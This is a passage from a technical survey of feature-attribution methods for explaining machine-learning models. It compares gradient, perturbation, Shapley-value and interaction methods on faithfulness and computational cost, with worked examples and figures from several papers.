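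The eight datasets may contain a shortcut of this kind. In one of them, the pattern is a raised section of height 2 that covers 30 steps in class 0 and 60 steps in class 1. The researchers standardised the series before training. If they standardised each series separately, subtracting the mean would lower the background more in class 1, because the longer raised section gives those series a higher mean. The background would average about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, so a network could identify the class from the background alone. On this dataset, most of the adjusted areas for class 1 were close to zero or negative. The researchers suggest that the attributions concentrated on the edges, but a shortcut could also explain the result.

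### Each family's characteristic error

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful explanation, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when the input is changed. Validity means that the changed input is the kind the model was trained on. In their view, gradient methods risk failing agreement, and perturbation methods risk failing validity.

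A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but people usually want to know about large ones, such as removing a word. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2, so it predicts that reducing x to 0 will lower the output by 2. The output actually falls by 1. The prediction would be accurate if the model were close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does not make models linear, though, and a user has no easy way to check whether a model is close to linear over a given change.

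Integrated Gradients corrects this error in the example, giving a score of exactly 1. But the points it uses between the baseline and the input may be off-distribution, such as half-faded images or embeddings that correspond to no word, a problem it partly shares with surrogate methods.

Masking directly measures how the model responds to large changes, but the masked inputs are often outside the training distribution. If a grey square on a photograph makes the model less confident, the cause may be the missing object or the unfamiliar square. This ambiguity affects LIME and KernelSHAP more than occlusion, because their masks often remove half the features or more, while occlusion changes one feature at a time.

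Deletion tests do not reveal this error, because they use the same unfamiliar inputs. A perturbation method can get an excellent score by correctly predicting how a model reacts to grey squares. This kind of faithfulness is useful to someone who expects parts of the input to be missing, but less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the model classified a complete scan as it did.

### Training models on masked inputs

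One way to fix the problem is to train the model on the altered inputs that its explanations will use. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues did this for time-series classifiers in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023). Turbé's team added perturbations to the training data so that the altered inputs in their tests would be more familiar to the model, according to Baer and colleagues.

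In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, proposed the same for language models from the start of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in gaps. For each training text, the procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a special mask token with probability t, and trains the model to restore the originals. The model therefore sees texts with anything from almost no gaps to almost nothing but gaps. The attribution for token i is

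αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without token i)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the output token, and "without" means that the mask token takes the place of token i. This is ordinary occlusion, but with a replacement that the model knows how to interpret.

The proposal handles validity well but does not guarantee agreement, because scores for removing one token at a time may not predict the effect of removing several. If two sentences state the same fact, masking either one may change nothing, so both get scores near zero, as occlusion gives both features zero for min(1, x₁ + x₂). Training on text with gaps could make this more common, since it teaches the model to infer a missing word from the words around it. The score then measures what a token adds to its context, which may be much less than how much the model relied on it in the full text.

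The other limitation is that the model has to be trained this way. Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing model on masked inputs also helps, but the guarantees are weaker and fine-tuning changes the model being explained. They report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is encouraging for anyone building a new model, although it is the developers' own assessment.

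### Disagreement and the limits of complete methods

The differences between methods are large enough to matter in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement and built measures from their answers. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Stricter versions also require those features to have the same rank or sign.

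For example, in the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", SHAP's top two words are the two uses of "great", while the gradient's are "nap" and "movie", so their top-two agreement is zero. LIME's top two by absolute score are the second "great" and "nap", so it shares one word with SHAP but gives that word the opposite sign.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. They found that the methods often disagreed and that data scientists tended to resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. The methods may measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is unfaithful. But someone who picks a method after seeing the results can often pick the conclusion too. Someone who controls the model can also manipulate the explanations produced by both surrogate and backward-propagation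 methods.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the range of possible models is rich enough, an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Neural networks are easily rich enough for the result to hold. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, are both complete and linear, so the result applies to both families.

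The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both return 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at that input, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so the score alone doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

The same thing can happen with many features. If x₁ has a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1, adding 2x₁ − 2x₁² to any model lowers the slope for x₁ at the input by 2. It leaves all of the model's Integrated Gradients scores and Shapley values unchanged, because the added term is zero at both values of x₁.

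Despite the theorem, these methods work well on a nearly linear model, and their scores account for the total change from the baseline. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient gets the slope right in both models, but in the second model it predicts that reducing x to 0 will raise the output by 1, when the output actually falls by 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to find out. In this example, one extra query is enough to learn what a small increase in x does. At x = 1.01, the first model returns 1.01 and the second returns about 0.99.

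## What each family costs to run

One extra query could settle that question because it concerned a small change to a single feature. Scoring every part of a large input takes much more work, and how much depends heavily on the method. For example, a series of 100 time steps and 10 variables has 1,000 cells to score:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
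| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 1,001 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 blocks of cells | 2,248 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, single cells | 4,048 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0 |

Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a general model with 1,000 features, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ feature subsets, a number with 302 digits. The KernelSHAP figures use the SHAP library's default of 2M + 2,048 queries for M features, which is also the default in RAPIDS, a collection of libraries for graphics processors (GPUs).

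A backward pass takes roughly one to two times as much computation as a forward pass. Integrated Gradients therefore takes about as much computation as 100 to 150 forward passes, and KernelSHAP on single cells takes 27 to 40 times as much as Integrated Gradients.

Grouping the cells into 100 blocks saves only 44% of the queries, because KernelSHAP's default includes a fixed 2,048 queries. The bigger benefit is having about 22 queries for each score instead of 4. But a block's score doesn't show which of its readings mattered, and opposite effects within a block can cancel out, as they can when TimeSHAP merges old events.

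Since version 0.47.0, the library's KernelSHAP has also defaulted to selecting only the top ten features, so at least 990 of the 1,000 cells would get a score of zero.

### Backgrounds and multiple outputs

These counts assume a single baseline. With a background dataset, KernelSHAP fills each masked input from every background row and averages the outputs, so 4,048 masks and 100 rows require 404,800 model runs. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a small summary of the data. Serramazza and colleagues used a single background series for the same reason. They averaged the series in each class and then averaged the classes, which worked better than a series of zeros.

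However, replacing the whole background with one average row can change the result. If f(x) = x² and the background values are −1 and 1, the average output is 1, but the output at the average value is 0.

Query-based methods compare more favourably when a model has several outputs, because one forward pass returns every output, while a backward pass explains only one. If the model forecasts 24 separate hours, Integrated Gradients needs 50 forward passes and 1,200 backward passes to explain them. KernelSHAP can reuse the same 4,048 queries for every hour, so it takes only about two or three times as much compute as Integrated Gradients.

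Adding up the outputs before the backward pass avoids the extra passes. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does this with the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. This gives one set of scores for the whole response, so it can't show which words of the prompt led to which parts of the response.

### Memory

A forward pass on its own can discard each layer's activations once later layers no longer need them. A backward pass uses those activations to calculate gradients or relevance, so the software has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. The memory this takes grows with the number of layers and the length of the input.

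Software can also save memory by storing only some layers' activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In a network of 64 similar layers, it could store the activations of every eighth layer and recompute the others eight layers at a time. It would then hold at most about 16 layers' activations at once instead of 64. This requires roughly one more forward pass.

LRP may need values that the software doesn't normally store, so DynamicLRP has to recover any that are missing. Lee and Millan Arias describe DynamicLRP's speed and memory use as practical on consumer hardware for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which are much smaller than most current language models.

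A surrogate method's queries don't need stored activations and are independent of each other. In batches of 64, 4,048 queries take 64 batches, which eight machines could split into eight each. Running them in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, or the bill if a provider charges for each query.

The points in Integrated Gradients are also independent, but each point in a batch needs memory for its own activations. Huang and Chan used 16 points in batches of eight, partly to limit memory use. They ran their models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU.

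### Measured times on language models

Huang and Chan also measured how long each method took to explain one IMDb film review:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (seconds) | Mistral-7B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
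| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

All the backward methods were faster than the two perturbation methods, ReAGent and Value Zeroing. On Llama, Value Zeroing took about 72 times as long as the gradient.

The difference in running time between Integrated Gradients and ReAGent is less certain because it depends on the settings. If Integrated Gradients' time grows in proportion to the number of points, it would take about 20 seconds with 50 points, longer than ReAGent took. But Huang and Chan reduced ReAGent's settings to make it practical to run, so it would also take longer with its full settings.

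These timings give only an indirect estimate of how long LIME or KernelSHAP would take, because neither ReAGent nor Value Zeroing fits a surrogate. The attention scores need only a forward pass, so their timing suggests that one pass takes about 0.3 seconds. At that speed, 500 LIME queries would take about two and a half minutes, and KernelSHAP's default of 2,448 queries for a 200-token review would take about 13 minutes. ContextCite's 32 masks would take about 10 seconds, though it usually scores sentences instead of tokens. These estimates assume one query at a time, and batching could make all of these times much shorter.

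### Choosing better masks

To reduce the number of queries KernelSHAP needs by getting more information from each one, Musco and Witter (2024) change how it selects masks in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

The standard method draws masks in proportion to their weights in the regression. Counting all the masks of each size, the probability of keeping s of n features is then proportional to

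1 / [ s(n − s) ]

With 100 features, KernelSHAP is about 25 times as likely to keep one feature as to keep 50. Musco and Witter instead use leverage scores, a statistical measure of how much a row of data can influence a regression. They prove that a mask's leverage score in this problem is

1 / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. The scores for each size therefore add up to 1, which makes the sampling simple: pick a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random mask of that size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, adjusts the regression weights to allow for the new probabilities. Shapley values also give every size equal total weight, so the change makes intuitive sense.

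With this sampling, the number of queries only has to grow in proportion to n log n, slightly faster than the number of features, n. The method then has a high probability of fitting the masked outputs almost as well as the true Shapley values do. The theorem leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the exact number of queries needed for 1,000 cells. The error in the scores can be larger when a weighted sum fits the model poorly.

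Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using boosted trees because TreeSHAP can calculate the exact values for comparison. The table shows the average error on three of the datasets with ten queries per feature. The error is the squared distance from the exact values, divided by the squared size of those values.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's optimised version | Leverage SHAP |
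|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimised version of KernelSHAP. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of queries, this improvement is about the same as doubling the queries would give. KernelSHAP would still need far more passes than computing a gradient.

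Much of Leverage SHAP's improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing each mask with its opposite, which optimised KernelSHAP already does. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

### A network that outputs Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output the Shapley values directly. Once trained, it explains each new input in one forward pass. Calculating thousands of true Shapley values as training examples would defeat the purpose, so FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression as its training objective. Each training step works as follows:

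1. Draw an input, a class and a random mask s. KernelSHAP's weights determine the probability of each mask.
2. Ask the network for a score φᵢ for every feature.
3. Make the scores complete by dividing any gap equally between them. For example, if three scores add up to 0.8 and should add up to 1.1, add 0.1 to each.
4. Compare the scores of the features that the mask keeps with the masked output, v(s), and adjust the network to reduce the error:

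error = [ v(s) − v(0) − Σ sᵢφᵢ ]²

Here v(0) is the output with every feature absent. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores that minimise this error on average are the exact Shapley values.

FastSHAP usually gets v(s) from another network, which it trains to reproduce the original model's predictions from masked inputs. This avoids averaging over a background dataset, but it makes the scores conditional Shapley values. FastSHAP can use marginal values instead, and Jethani and colleagues found it accurate with those too.

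On data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The datasets had between 12 and 96 features, so the test does not show how accurate FastSHAP would be with 1,000 cells. KernelSHAP's users can also get a more accurate answer for an important case by running more model evaluations, whereas users of FastSHAP would have to train FastSHAP's network further.

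FastSHAP also reportedly beat Integrated Gradients on images in tests that keep or remove the highest-scoring pixels. These tests probably favour FastSHAP because it learns from masked images.

### Searching for interactions

A single score per feature can't show that "not" and "bad" have a different effect together than apart. *SPEX* (2025) finds such interactions by applying a Fourier transform to the masks. If f(S) is the output when the model sees only the features in S, then

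f(S) = Σ over all sets T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

where |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that the mask keeps. A large coefficient F(T) means that the features in T matter as a group.

In the earlier example with "not" and "bad", the four probabilities give coefficients of −0.175 for "not", −0.025 for "bad" and 0.225 for the pair, plus a constant of 0.475. Because there are only two words, doubling the single-word coefficients and reversing their signs gives the KernelSHAP scores, 0.35 and 0.05. KernelSHAP doesn't report the pair's coefficient, which is the largest of the three.

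With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that most of them are close to zero. It queries the model with masks chosen to sort the coefficients into groups. When a group contains only one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the set of features that coefficient belongs to. For 100 features and interactions of up to five, it needs about 20,000 queries. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but running it on a large language model would take a great deal of compute.

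*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes another pattern that reduces the number of queries. When a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from an important group were also important.

Boosted trees learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs as a surrogate, and calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients gave a simpler summary of the trees that preserved their accuracy.

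ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX using about a tenth of the queries. Total running time fell by less because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast on DistilBERT, a small language model, and about five times as fast on CLIP, a larger model that compares images with text. The speedup should be greater on models that take longer to query.

Butler and colleagues also found ProxySPEX about 15–25% more faithful than lasso, which gives each feature a single score. They measured faithfulness by how well each method predicted the model's outputs on new masks. Although ProxySPEX needs few queries for an interaction method, the tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or about 20,000 to 80,000 queries for 1,000 cells. KernelSHAP's default is 4,048, so someone who needs only one score per cell would not save any queries by switching to ProxySPEX.

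### Shortcuts for long texts

A language model may read hundreds of sentences before it answers a question. Removing each sentence in turn takes one query per sentence, and each query processes nearly all of the text again. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines three ways to reduce this work.

Removing sentences one at a time takes less computation if the software reuses earlier calculations. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so removing sentence 60 doesn't affect the calculations for sentences 1 to 59. The software can store those calculations in a key-value cache. With 100 sentences of equal length, removing each in turn means processing 9,900 sentences without a cache and 4,950 with one. The scores are the same, apart from rounding. The cache helps LIME much less because a random mask often removes one of the first few sentences, and the model then has to reprocess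 everything after it.

Hierarchical attribution reduces the number of queries. It first removes whole paragraphs one at a time, then removes single sentences only from the paragraphs that mattered most. For 100 sentences split evenly across ten paragraphs, testing every paragraph and then each sentence in the two most important takes 30 queries instead of 100. This can miss important sentences if two paragraphs state the same fact, because removing either paragraph alone may change the output too little for the method to test its sentences.

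The third shortcut is to run the queries on a smaller model. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one cuts the computation about ninefold. Combining all three shortcuts in this example would cut it roughly 60-fold. However, Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller model may rely on different sentences from the larger one.

### One explanation or many

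Methods that train a network in advance need a lot of computation up front but little for each explanation. If FastSHAP trains on 10,000 inputs, with 32 masks for each, and goes through the data ten times, it needs 3.2 million model evaluations before it can explain anything. If KernelSHAP needs 2,000 evaluations per explanation, FastSHAP starts to save computation after about 1,600 explanations, or somewhat later if one counts the work of training the network itself. This could suit a bank that explains every loan decision, but not a researcher who wants to explain five predictions. The bank would also have to retrain the explainer whenever it changed the model.

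The energy-based surrogate for language models needs about 20,000 queries in advance. Text-only LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so it reaches the same total after about 20 prompts. Computing a gradient requires no advance queries.

The computation needed for each attribution adds up in large studies. Admoni and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations of their answers depend on the same words of the prompt as the answers do. An earlier study that used SHAP had covered only about 100 examples because of the computation required. Admoni and colleagues instead used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients, and collected attributions for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. LIME needed 500 queries per attribution, while Integrated Gradients needed 25 points, each with a forward and a backward pass.

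Despite these counts, Admoni and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as more computationally demanding than LIME, though less demanding than SHAP. They don't report timings or explain the ranking. One possible reason is that they ran LIME on an optimised version of the models and Integrated Gradients on the original version. LIME's queries are also easier to run in large batches. For a large study, timing both methods on the hardware it will use is therefore more reliable than comparing pass counts.

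The choice of attribution method can also affect the conclusions. Admoni and colleagues trained models to give explanations that depended on the same words as their answers. The improvement carried over to other subjects but not to the other attribution method, so a method that needs less compute may not be a substitute for one that needs more.

### The labour of writing rules

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but someone may first have to write rules for the network. Lee and Millan Arias suggest that a large comparison of gradients, attention, SHAP and LIME on transformers left out LRP because of the effort of writing these rules.

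Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours writing and testing LRP rules for a new architecture, and LRP then takes one second per explanation while LIME takes 155 seconds. LRP would save 40 hours of machine time after about 935 explanations. But an engineer's time costs more than a GPU's. If an hour of it costs 20 times as much, the savings would cover the cost of the engineer's work only after about 18,700 explanations.

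DynamicLRP could greatly reduce this labour, though the engineer would still have to write any missing rules and check that the scores were faithful. Integrated Gradients needs no such rules, so it may be less work overall than LRP for a team with a new architecture and only a few predictions to explain, even though it takes more passes.
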